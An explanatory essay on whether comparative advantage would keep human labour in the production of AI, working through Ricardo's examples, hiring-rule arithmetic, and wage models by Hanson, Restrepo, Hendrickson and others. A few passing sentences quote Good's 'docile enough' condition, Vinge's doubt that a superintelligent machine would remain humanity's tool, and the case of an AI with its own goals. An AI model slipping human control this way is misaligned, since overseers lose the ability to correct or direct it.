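# Comparative advantage and whether advanced AI would still use human labour in its own production

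## The question and the economics it rests on

Comparative advantage is the principle, from the theory of international trade, that a producer who is better than others at every task can still gain by leaving some tasks to them. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to a more recent debate about whether machines will one day design and build their successors without people. If the principle holds in this case, a machine that outdoes people at everything might still use human labour, even to make better machines. That depends on costs as much as on ability.

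### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the classic case for expecting people to drop out of AI development in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and AI progress would accelerate rapidly, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

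He had held the view for some years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the decisive step comes when builders educate a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, explain to it how they built it, and set it to work on a successor that is bigger and "far more economical". Human scientists might then have to accept a lesser role, and efficient robots would cause unemployment. One of the volume's associate editors added that human scientists might nevertheless keep an advantage on some very hard problems, because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

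Good makes two claims without distinguishing them. In the 1959 lecture and the famous sentence of 1965, he claims that people will no longer need to invent or to work. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, he goes further and predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a person can be worth employing on a project even when they are unnecessary to it.

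### The missing premise about cost

Much of the later dispute over Good has concerned whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) lays out a range of positions, several of which involve cost. In the most pessimistic, engineers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but few do, because "humans can be produced more cheaply". In a middle view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI progress comes mainly from the whole world economy for some time, because any single AI is small beside an economy of seven billion people. Yudkowsky himself defends the possibility of very fast self-improvement. He also writes that a rational agency will "purchase resources where they are cheapest", and human labour is one of the resources it could buy.

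Who should do a task depends on what else each worker could do with the time, as well as on who is better at it. The Econlib essay *AI and Comparative Advantage* (May 2026) gives the example of a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who does everything twice as fast as the apprentice. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because winding yarn would take the master away from the loom.

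Good's premise is that the machine is better at design. To conclude that people leave the process, he also needs a premise about what it pays the machine, or its owner, to do with the machine's time. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) states the relevant comparison exactly. In its model a person does a task in one hour at wage w. The AI method takes k/γ units of computing power, where k is the requirement of the task (retries included) and γ the efficiency of the AI, at a price of p per unit. It also takes v hours of human review and correction. Both methods deliver the same accepted output, so the firm hands the task to AI exactly when

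pk/γ + wv ≤ w.

Suppose the wage is $60 and review takes a tenth of an hour. The AI does the task if the computing power costs $54 or less. If it costs $80, the person does the task. For a machine that needs no human checking, v is zero, so the machine does the work when the computing power costs no more than the wage. Good may have assumed that this condition would hold, since he expected the machine to design more economical successors, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee it.

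### Ricardo's example

A producer has an *absolute advantage* in a good when it can make more of it than another producer can with the same amount of time or resources. It has a *comparative advantage* when it gives up less of other things to make the good than the other producer would. The *opportunity cost* of a task is what a producer gives up by not doing the best alternative.

The standard illustration comes from the English economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In it, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 men to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. The economist Morales Meoqui explains that these figures are the labour needed to produce the amounts the two countries trade, rather than the labour needed per yard or per barrel, which is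 how readers often interpret them.

| | Men for the cloth | Men for the wine | Wine given up for the cloth | Cloth given up for the wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

Portugal has the absolute advantage in both goods. But the 90 men who make cloth in Portugal could instead have made 90/80 of the traded amount of wine, while the 100 men who make it in England could have made only 100/120. England gives up less wine to make cloth, so its comparative advantage is in cloth and Portugal's is in wine. When they trade, England uses 100 men to make cloth and exchanges it for wine that would have taken 120 of its men to make, which frees 20 for other work. Portugal frees 10, because the wine it trades takes 80 men to make and the cloth it receives would have taken 90.

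A footnote in the same chapter is closer to the case of a machine and a person. Ricardo imagines two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. If the weaker man makes one hat or one pair of shoes in an hour, the stronger makes 1.2 hats or 1.33 pairs. To make a hat, the stronger man gives up 1.11 pairs of shoes and the weaker man gives up one pair, so both do better if the stronger man makes only shoes. Each man's scarce resource is his own working day, which he cannot transfer to the other.

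### What the result assumes

Ricardo's example has several conditions built into it, and a good deal of the argument over AI is about whether they carry over.

The two parties to a trade own themselves and what they work with. England and Portugal trade because each gains by it, each keeps what it receives, and neither can seize the other's looms or vineyards. Horses are the usual counterexample. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the automobile. Horses never owned the land that fed them, and their owners decided how many to breed. Current AI systems do not own themselves either. Companies decide what to run on their computers, so the company bears the opportunity cost when a machine does one job instead of another.

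Each side also has a fixed stock of resources, as Ricardo made explicit. He wrote that if capital moved freely, England's capitalists and consumers in both countries would be better off if English capital and labour moved to Portugal and both the wine and the cloth were made there. In his account, English capital stayed in English cloth-making only because its owners feared for their property abroad and were reluctant to leave home. So the weaker producer keeps its place in the trade only if capital stays where it is. The parallel worry about AI is that investors can use capital to build more machines, whereas the weaver's master could not add to his own hours.

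In the example, trade has no transaction costs. Nobody has to explain an order, wait for it or inspect it. Am I Stronger Yet's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* lists transaction costs among the things that reassuring uses of the principle ignore. It adds that people can adapt to new work only within limits and would probably use valuable inputs less efficiently than an AI would.

Finally, each country can fall back on its own production. Without trade, Portugal would have to move some of its capital into cloth, and would still have cloth, though less of it and probably of worse quality. The gain from trade is measured against that fallback, but the result doesn't guarantee that the fallback will remain available when a stronger producer starts bidding for the same land and food. Ricardo described this danger in a later chapter, "On Machinery". In his example, a farmer who employs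 a hundred men finds that the food of fifty of them would bring a greater return if he fed it to horses. The farmer gains by switching, but the men are worse off unless his extra income is large enough to employ them as well.

### What goes into making AI

Ricardo's one reassurance to workers in the same chapter was that capital kept in the country must create demand for some labour, because machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and cannot be made without their labour. That reasoning would fail if Good's forecast were taken to its end and machines could be made and run without people.

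Producing AI takes research (choosing what to try, writing code and running experiments), training data, chips and the plants that make them, electricity, data centres, and the robots that might take over physical work. Good's premise is about intellectual activities, so it covers research and chip design directly. It covers physical work such as laying cable only indirectly, through robots that the machines would first have to design and that people or machines would then have to build.

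Economists have often treated AI as a kind of capital and left out the people who make it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) instead models AI as a product of labour. In this model, workers whose skills go into AI production earn a premium as adoption grows. Other workers only keep a constant share of national income, and the first group would do no better than that if they too worked solely on final goods. The model assumes that making AI uses human labour, and the dispute is over how long that will remain true.

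For research, the dispute depends on the difference between "mostly" and "fully" automated. Research is mostly automated when machines do most of it and people do the rest. *Full automation of research* means that research continues at full speed with no human labour. Mostly automated research can be far from full automation even when people do only a small part of the work, because that part may limit the speed of the whole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that many cognitive tasks may still require people after AI has become cheap and plentiful, and that these tasks would become economic bottlenecks, with growing pressure to automate them too.

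The presence of people in research is weak evidence that research still depends on them. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, separates bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model of an economy where computing power can do every valuable job, expanding computing power automates all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people, but their labour no longer limits growth.

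### Four questions that debates run together

The question of whether comparative advantage will preserve human work can mean at least four things: whether the efficient arrangement uses some human labour, whether it pays a good wage, whether that wage is enough to live on, or whether whoever is in charge will choose that arrangement. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Comparative advantage bears most directly on whether there is any use for human labour at all. Econlib makes the hopeful case that, because human work is limited by time and AI by computing power, it is wasteful to use computing power on work people could do as long as it is scarce. The economist Noah Smith's heavily criticised Noahpinion post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is more guarded than its title. In a 2026 repost, Smith explained that he had claimed only that such jobs were possible,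 but many readers thought he had promised them.

People might also stay employed for a reason largely unrelated to scarce computing power. In the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a person can earn more than an AI that far exceeds humans in every domain, provided the person is sufficiently better at coordinating a team. But in one scenario, where productive workers outnumber coordinators ten to one, both groups' wages fall as the AI improves. The productive workers leave employment, and the coordinators move into teams of AIs, where they still earn more than they could elsewhere.

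Comparative advantage does not hold wages up. An employer will not pay more for an hour of human work than the cost of the computing power that would replace it. Restrepo finds that wages converge to this cost and that labour's share of national income converges to zero. The falling share does not by itself mean that wages fall to zero, since total output in his model keeps growing with computing power. Even so, *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks while earning a fraction of what they earn now.

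Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how machines may remove the floor that keeps wages high enough to cover upkeep, the resources it takes to keep a person alive and able to work. In an economy of humans alone, wages below subsistence shrink the workforce until pay recovers. If machines can do all the same work, the floor becomes the cost of the machines' energy, which may be far below the cost of feeding a person. The author puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. These are guesses about wages alone, and people might still live well on dividends, public benefits or charity.

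The arrangement that would produce the most only comes about if someone chooses it, and that person may have a different goal. In Ricardo's example, a capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 of it on wages and makes a profit of £2,000 a year. One year he has half his workers build a machine. Afterwards total output has fallen and he has only £5,500 left to pay workers, but his capital and profit are the same as before.

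If a machine is capable enough, the decision may not rest with an employer. Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which people often leave out when they quote him. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quotes the condition in *Technological Singularity*, but he did not expect it to be met. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

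## How comparative advantage divides the work of building machines

The case for keeping people in AI development is strongest when nobody can add more computing power. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and uses it to build better AI. Its current AI is better than people at every part of the job. The AI can't spend the same hour on two tasks, so a person who takes over some of its work frees it to do other work. Noah Smith's argument in Noahpinion also depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people.

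### Designs and tests

Suppose each improvement to the AI takes one design and one test. In one *instance-hour* (an hour of work by one running copy), the AI can produce 10 designs or run 2 tests. In an hour, a person can produce a tenth of a design or run 1 test. The AI is therefore a hundred times as productive as a person at design and twice as productive at testing.

| | Designs per hour | Tests per hour | Designs given up per test | Tests given up per design |
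|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Working alone, the AI needs 0.1 instance-hours to design each improvement and 0.5 to test it, or 0.6 in total. With 1,000 instance-hours it makes about 1,667 improvements (1,000/0.6) and spends five-sixths of its time on testing.

Suppose the company also has 100 hours of human work, and the people spend all of it on tests. The AI can then move some of its time from testing to design. If it designs for 175 hours and tests for 825, it produces 1,750 designs and 1,650 tests, and the people supply the other 100 tests. The total is 1,750 improvements, 5% more than the AI makes alone.

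The extra output comes entirely from the AI time that people free up. A test takes the AI half an instance-hour, so each human hour spent testing frees half an instance-hour. A hundred human hours free 50 instance-hours, enough for another 83 improvements at 0.6 instance-hours each. If the same people had worked on design, they would have produced 10 designs in their 100 hours. The AI could have made those in one instance-hour, so the company would have gained fewer than two improvements. A human hour frees fifty times as much AI time in testing as in design, even though the AI is better at both.

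With 10,000 human hours, people can run every test while the AI only designs, and the company makes 10,000 improvements, six times as many as the AI makes alone. Each of those hours adds about 0.83 of an improvement. Beyond 10,000 hours, people would have to do some of the designing too, and each further hour would add only about 0.09.

An Econlib essay gives a present-day parallel from medicine. Algorithms have surpassed radiologists at reading chest X-rays, even for uncommon diseases, but radiologists still talk to patients and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. The essay argues that this is because the compute needed for those conversations could be used to diagnose thousands of other scans. That may be part of the reason, but even with plentiful compute, radiologists would keep this work if AI did it badly or hospitals did not trust AI with it.

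### The hiring rule and the wage ceiling

The example leads to a general rule for when a company should hire a person. As before, w is the hourly wage and p the price of compute, now counted in instance-hours. On a given task, a person produces H units an hour and the AI produces A units per instance-hour. To replace an hour of the person's work, the company needs H/A instance-hours, which cost pH/A. It therefore hires the person when

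w < pH/A.

The right-hand side is the *wage ceiling*, the most an employer would pay for an hour of human work. In the example, H/A is one half for tests and one hundredth for designs. If an instance-hour costs $50, the company will pay a human tester up to $25 an hour and a human designer up to 50 cents.

A company that can rent compute, or rent out its own, uses the market price of an instance-hour as p. If it can do neither, p is the value of what the company could otherwise have made with that instance-hour, which in the example is 1.67 improvements. A tester's hour saves half of that, or 0.83 of an improvement. So a company that values AI progress very highly also values its human testers highly, as long as it cannot get more compute.

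Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which all wages converge to this ceiling. A person's labour still has value when an AI can do the same job, because the compute the AI would need has other uses.

The wage can be far below the ceiling. According to Econlib, comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. If many people can run tests and few have a better offer, they will undercut one another and the company will keep most of the gain. If several AI companies compete for a few good testers, the wage will rise towards $25.

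Whether people help produce AI also depends on what they can earn elsewhere. Suppose they can earn $40 an hour as therapists because patients prefer a human. The AI company will pay a tester at most $25 an hour, so it will run all the tests on its own machines. People would then have well-paid work because of their comparative advantage, but none of it would be in producing AI.

### Hendrickson on rising productivity

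In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) uses the same rule to reject the idea that machines will do everything once they are better at everything. In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up 4, so Betty should grow bananas and Adam carrots. Adam then discovers a technology that makes him ten times as productive at both crops. He can now grow more of either crop than Betty can, but he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

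The same thing happens with designs and tests when the AI becomes ten times as productive at both. The result is less reassuring when the AI improves at only one.

| AI output per instance-hour | Improvements, AI alone | Improvements with 100 human hours of testing | Gain per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 designs or 2 tests | 1,667 | 1,750 | 0.83 |
| 100 designs or 20 tests | 16,667 | 16,750 | 0.83 |
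| 100 designs or 2 tests | 1,961 | 2,059 | 0.98 |
| 10 designs or 20 tests | 6,667 | 6,700 | 0.33 |

When the AI becomes ten times better at everything, people still do testing, and each human hour adds as many improvements as before, but people's share of the total falls from about 5% to 0.5%. If the AI gets better only at design, human testers become more valuable because testing then limits the AI more, whereas they become less valuable if it gets better only at testing.

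People nearly always have a comparative advantage in something, but it can be worth very little. If the AI became a hundred times as productive at testing and no better at design, it would be two hundred times better than people at testing and still a hundred times better at design. People's comparative advantage would move to design, the task they are worst at, so they would do best to switch to it. An hour of their work would then add less than a tenth of an improvement.

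Hendrickson's rule, w/L(j) < c/A(j), is the hiring rule above in other symbols. L(j) and A(j) are the productivity of workers and of AI at task j, and c is the price of a unit of compute. A company can rank its tasks by how productive people are at them relative to AI. People get the tasks at the top of the list, and the wage relative to the price of compute determines how far down the list they go. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo's *Tasks At Work* (2025) reviews economic research that uses such models, in which industries assign tasks to workers with different skills or to capital, and comparative advantage governs how one replaces another.

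Hendrickson considers the objection that if A(j) keeps rising for every task, AI will eventually be cheaper at all of them. He replies that better AI also changes prices. It increases demand for compute and reduces demand for labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again cheaper for some tasks. He applies the same reasoning to a third grower, Chris, who does not have the lowest opportunity cost of the three in either crop but still finds work because wages adjust.

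He also expects new tasks to appear. A richer society makes more kinds of goods and divides its work more finely, and cheap labour gives people a reason to invent tasks that use it. This is plausible for the economy as a whole, but the hiring rule applies to new tasks too, so they will keep people in AI research only if people are relatively good at them. For example, a laboratory that needs a new kind of experiment will give it to people only if they can do it for less than the compute would cost.

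The argument about prices is sound when compute is fixed, but it implies that people stay employed because their labour becomes cheaper relative to machines. Hendrickson concedes that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence. He then considers whether firms would invest in automation or in new labour-intensive tasks. That depends on which brings the higher return, which comparative advantage alone does not determine.

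### Krier's tool and its critics

Séb Krier works on policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work about as well as people. Krier discussed its economics in a personal capacity in Justified Posteriors' *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He also built a small interactive website that divides work between ten people and ten AIs. Even when the AIs are much better at everything, output is highest when the people do some of the work.

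In the tool's solution, people make artisan crafts and furniture and provide therapy, while the AIs do jobs such as AI research. This is a discouraging result for human labour in AI production, because everyone has work but no people work on AI.

One critic argued that comparative advantage does not meaningfully apply to such a world. If people can make nothing that an AI wants, they have nothing to trade, and an AI has no use for handmade furniture. The critic also objected that the tool fixes the number of AIs at ten, although companies can run more copies, and that people need food and shelter, which their work might not pay for. A stronger party may also take what it wants instead of trading for it.

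Another critic defended the tool as an accurate illustration of comparative advantage and thought the principle almost always applies. But the critic argued that the principle matters little, because it determines who does which tasks without guaranteeing anyone's pay, and the wage for human work can still fall towards zero.

The design-and-test example supports the second critic as long as people own the machines. The company wants tests, people can supply them, and their work increases output however much better the AI is. The objection that people have nothing to offer is strongest when an AI has its own goals and nobody is paying it to make things people want. Even then, people would have something to offer if they could do any of the work the AI needed for those goals, such as testing its successors.

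Krier's side replied that he had been writing about AGI, as he had said when he announced the tool, and not about superintelligence, which would far surpass people. This narrows the claim considerably. But the critic pointed out that the website also has a section on superintelligence, and that even its AGI section includes AI research at a thousand times the human level. Under the hiring rule, though, a thousandfold advantage in research makes people nearly worthless as researchers without affecting their value in other tasks.

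Krier has said that comparative advantage alone would not make AI development go well, and that people would need other mechanisms to flourish. In later writing he argues that a person keeps a comparative advantage as long as people and AGI together achieve "even a marginal gain over AGI alone". Such a gain is enough to justify employing someone whose wage the company has already paid, but for a new hire the gain has to be worth more than the wage. The 100 human hours in the example add 83 improvements, but if the testers ask for $30 an hour and an instance-hour costs $50, the company would do better to spend the money on compute, if it can rent any.

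Krier expects the period in which people and AI both contribute to last some ten to twenty years. He thinks it would end only when AI is so superior that people get in the way, compute is highly abundant, bottlenecks have disappeared, and nobody wants anything made by people. Human work in AI's own production could end before all these conditions are met, because demand for human therapists or musicians might last indefinitely without giving anyone a job in a chip factory or an AI laboratory. Krier also describes a later stage in which superintelligent systems produce what people ask for and would prefer people to stay out of the process.

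### Tabarrok on imperfect substitutes

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a more optimistic case, based partly on history. He says workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least two hundred years, even though machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on other things that took labour to make. It also gave each worker more equipment. Computers, for example, replaced human calculators but made engineers and traders more productive.

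Tabarrok also compares AGI to the growth of the human population. Over three centuries, trade and better transport made the average worker compete with tens or hundreds of millions more people, many of whom were better at every task. Less skilled workers still became richer, because a person who teaches at a university cannot work on an assembly line at the same time. Tabarrok expects advanced AIs to face constraints too, though different ones.

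The comparison between skilled people and AI is weaker than it looks. A skilled person is expensive to raise and educate, and the process takes about twenty years, so the number of skilled people grew slowly. Each also needs as much food as anyone else, so they could not work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. AI has neither limitation, so the comparison holds only if something else keeps compute scarce.

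Tabarrok answers the comparison with horses by arguing that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AIs are imperfect substitutes for people. This distinction is not part of comparative advantage. Two workers are *perfect substitutes* at a task if a fixed amount of one's work can always replace an hour of the other's. In the design-and-test example, people and AI are perfect substitutes at testing because half an instance-hour always does the work of one human hour, so the wage ceiling for a tester is always half the price of an instance-hour.

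When human and AI labour are imperfect substitutes, more AI can make human labour more valuable. If human tests caught faults that the AI's tests missed, the company would want some of each, and it would be willing to pay more for human tests as the AI produced more designs. In the extreme case where the AI could not test at all, the 1,000 instance-hours would produce no improvements without people. With 100 human hours of testing, the company could make 100 improvements, and more compute would not raise that number.

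Whether people and AI are imperfect substitutes depends on what AI can do, which can't be worked out from comparative advantage. One commenter replied to Tabarrok that his conclusion depends entirely on doubting that AI will become capable and cheap enough. If an AI could do everything a person can with fewer resources, it would be more productive to give it the resources that keep the person alive. Another commenter defended Tabarrok by pointing out that chess engines play far better than the best players and cost much less, yet professional players still have jobs. But they keep those jobs because audiences want to watch people play. Chip design doesn't need an audience, so the example is weak evidence about whether AI would use human labour in its own production.

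Tabarrok gives two more reasons to think machines will not displace people as they displaced horses. People can use new technology and equipment to become more productive, and they own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. Better tools could keep people useful in AI research, while spending on human-made goods would mostly create jobs elsewhere. He acknowledges that his argument is not a mathematical deduction and that higher wages are not guaranteed.

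### How much the example proves

The design-and-test example shows that people can still be useful to the owner of a machine that is better than them at every task. If compute is fixed, people can increase output by doing some of the necessary work, as long as this saves more compute than it uses, including the compute for briefing them and checking their work.

The example also assumes that a human test is as good as the AI's. Am I Stronger Yet objects that human work may be of lower quality. Suppose people wrongly pass a faulty design in one test out of ten, while the AI makes no such mistakes. If the company loses only that one improvement, which takes 0.6 instance-hours to replace, a human hour still frees 0.44 instance-hours on average. But if each faulty design ruins ten instance-hours of later work, human testing wastes more compute than it saves, and the company should not use people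 even if they work for free.

The amount of human work could be large or tiny. With 1,000 instance-hours, 10,000 hours of human testing multiply output by six, while 100 hours increase it by 5%. Employment does not show how much comparative advantage contributes, since people may have jobs for other reasons. The writer David Oks, for example, thinks the inefficiency of organisations protects workers. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss* replies that organisational friction, rather than comparative advantage, protects many routine office jobs, and predicts that this friction will erode.

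Pay is just as uncertain. If an instance-hour costs $50, a tester can earn up to $25 an hour, which is a living wage in most of the world. If it costs 20 cents, a tester can earn at most 10 cents an hour, or a dollar for a ten-hour day. The company would still gain by hiring people at 9 cents an hour, but they could not live on it.

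## What happens to human work when computing power can be multiplied

In Ricardo's example there is only one Portugal, so the Portuguese have to choose between making cloth and making wine. But anyone with enough chips and electricity can run another copy of an AI, so a company that is short of testers can buy more compute instead of hiring people. Companies are already buying a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

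### The example with more compute

In the design-and-test example, 100 hours of human testing add 83 improvements, or 5%, when the company has 1,000 instance-hours. With 2,000 instance-hours, the AI makes 3,333 improvements alone, and the same testing still adds 83, or 2.5%. Each further doubling of compute halves that percentage again, unless the number of testers also doubles.

A smaller share does not by itself put the testers out of work, because an hour of testing adds 0.83 of an improvement whether the company has a thousand instance-hours or a million. Their jobs are at risk if the price of compute falls. When the supply of compute is fixed, an instance-hour is worth whatever the company could make with it, even if it cost very little to produce. When suppliers can add more, they keep building as long as the rent exceeds the cost of chips, buildings and electricity. Competition pushes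 the price down towards that cost, and the wage ceiling falls with it.

| Price of an instance-hour | Ceiling for a designer | Ceiling for a tester | Ceiling for a tester if the AI becomes ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $25 | $2.50 |
| $10 | $0.10 | $5 | $0.50 |
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.05 |

The last column shows where Hendrickson's argument about prices fails. With fixed compute, a tenfold improvement in the AI makes an instance-hour ten times as valuable, so human work keeps its value. But if suppliers can provide more compute at the old cost, the price of an instance-hour need not rise. If it stays the same, the company needs only a tenth as much compute to replace a tester, so it will offer a tester only a tenth as much.

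People leave production altogether when even the task that suits them best pays too little, that is, when

the highest value of pH/A on any task < w₀,

where w₀ is the lowest hourly wage they will accept. For people with no other income, w₀ cannot stay below upkeep cost for long. Suppose upkeep costs $20 a day and a person works ten hours, so that w₀ is $2. Testing has the higher ceiling in the example, at half the price of an instance-hour, so people leave when an instance-hour costs less than $4. If the AI becomes ten times as productive, they leave at any price below $40. People with savings or public benefits can afford to work for less than their upkeep, though they can also afford to refuse. People with better offers leave sooner. The therapists who earn $40 an hour would not test for the company unless an instance-hour cost at least $80.

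### Hanson's model of growth

The example takes the price of compute as given. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model of the whole economy to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then drive them down. Output in the model is

Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ, with L = H + U.

The letters have different meanings here than in the hiring rule. A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. L is labour, which comes from H people and from U machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour and ordinary computers multiply each other, so more computers make each worker more productive. Intelligent machines only add to the number of workers, so they compete with people.

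A worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. As long as intelligent machines cost too much to build, U is zero and the wage is αY/H. Wages then rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Meanwhile computers get cheaper. An investor who buys a machine worker at price P needs it to earn interest at rate I, and also to make up for the rate d at which computer prices fall, since the same machine would have cost less later. Once wages are high enough to cover both, investors keep adding machine workers until

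αY/(H + U) = (I + d)P.

Human workers now also earn the amount on the right-hand side. If interest rates are steady, their wages fall at the same rate as the price of computers.

Hanson chose cautious numbers, with computer prices halving every two years. Before the change, output grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, while wages halve every two years. After a decade at those rates, output would have grown about ninetyfold and a wage of $40 an hour would have fallen to $1.25. People who kept a constant share of the capital would become much richer, but those with only their wages could fall below subsistence if machines cost less to keep than people do.

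In a second version of the model, the change is gradual instead of sudden. As in Hendrickson's ranking of tasks, people keep the jobs above a border, where their advantage over computers is largest, and computers take the rest. The wage equals what a computer earns multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border, which is the wage ceiling again. As computers get cheaper, the border moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, which slows the fall in wages. This shift can stop the fall only if there is no limit to the human advantage across the remaining jobs. If the largest human advantage in any job is, say, a thousandfold, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

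Hanson allows one exception, for services that people might want only from other people, perhaps because being served by a real person confers status. If such jobs kept a twentieth of output for human labour, wages would rise with output again, and the economy would double every 27 months rather than every 18. This exception would do little for human work in AI's own production, because buyers seem unlikely to pay for the status of having a person test a chip.

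In another variant of Hanson's model, experience makes technology better and computers cheaper. A small reduction in the exponent on human labour, from 0.25 to 0.241, then cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and can no longer settle at a steady rate, which resembles Good's intelligence explosion on the scale of a whole economy.

Hanson's model is of little use for judging whether people would keep working in AI production longer than in other industries. Hanson assumes that producing a computer takes the same mix of inputs as producing anything else, and that builders can make machine workers instantly, so human labour in the model becomes unimportant everywhere at once. The model also leaves out new kinds of jobs.

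### Restrepo's wage result

Restrepo's model leads to the same collapse in labour's share of income but a better outcome for wages. An hour of human work can always stand in for some amount of compute. Leaving aside work that growth does not depend on, Restrepo shows that output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s)).

Q is the economy's total compute and A is the output from one more unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), which stands for compute-equivalent units, is the compute it takes to replace one of them at the task where replacing them takes the most. The formula treats people as a small addition to the stock of compute. Since everyone earns what they add, the wage for skill s is

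W(s) = A·CEU(s).

Labour's share of income is the second term in the brackets divided by the whole. The number of people barely changes while Q keeps growing, so the share tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. On those figures, the brains of eight billion people would add less than one part in 10²⁶ to the computers' total.

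Restrepo explains why machines would end up doing some of every kind of necessary work, although Ricardo's logic seems to suggest that they would leave some kinds entirely to people. If people and machines each specialised while compute grew and the number of people didn't, the economy would produce more and more of what machines make but a fixed amount of what people make. In the design-and-test example, designs and tests match when the AI spends all of its 1,000 instance-hours designing and people spend all of their 10,000 hours testing. If the company doubles its compute and the AI still only designs, it will have 20,000 designs but only 10,000 tests. It does better if the AI spends about 833 of its 2,000 hours testing alongside people, which yields 11,667 improvements. People are still useful, but compute now does some of every task and its price governs what they can earn.

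Wages keep falling in Hanson's model but settle at a constant level in Restrepo's, because the models make different assumptions about which inputs are scarce. Restrepo assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce, so one more unit of compute adds the same output however much there is already. Hanson assumes that doubling all the inputs yields less than double the output, so each additional machine worker is worth less than the one before.

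Restrepo's assumption also supports the claim that total wages would be higher after AGI arrives than before. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn the old wages there. If the economy is already using everyone efficiently, moving them cannot raise total output, so they must have been adding at least as much in the economy with AGI. But the people in the zone would need land and energy, and if data centres compete for both, the zone may no longer be able to produce what it used to. The argument then fails, as Restrepo acknowledges. He adds that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that combined income from wages and land would rise in any case, but a tester who owns no land would receive none of the land income.

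How wages reach their new level depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if the limit is compute, total wages rise throughout, though wages for particular skills fall temporarily. If compute is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, wages can drop abruptly when machines take over the last task that needs a given skill. In his Noahpinion post, Smith describes a similar result from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their model, human labour remains a highly valuable complement to machines until machines take over the last task. People then suddenly become a poor substitute for machines, and wages collapse, though not to zero.

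### Smith's limit on compute

Smith argues that compute constrains AI as hours constrain a person. Suppose an AI doctor using a gigaflop (a unit of computing speed) provides $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment, and a human doctor provides $200. The same gigaflop would provide $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer. It therefore makes sense to use the gigaflop for engineering and leave the appointment to the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it.

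The example works only if the hospital cannot get another gigaflop cheaply. If a gigaflop costs $500, the hospital can keep the AI engineer running and add an AI doctor. After paying for the compute, it gains $500 from the appointment, more than the human doctor would bring in even if she worked for free.

Many readers put this objection to Smith, who replied that no amount of compute would defeat his argument. He reasoned that more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the opportunity cost of using AI for minor tasks therefore keeps rising. But this cost need not keep rising. The price of compute depends on the least valuable use that still receives any, so if compute grows faster than the list of good uses for it, the price falls even while society grows richer.

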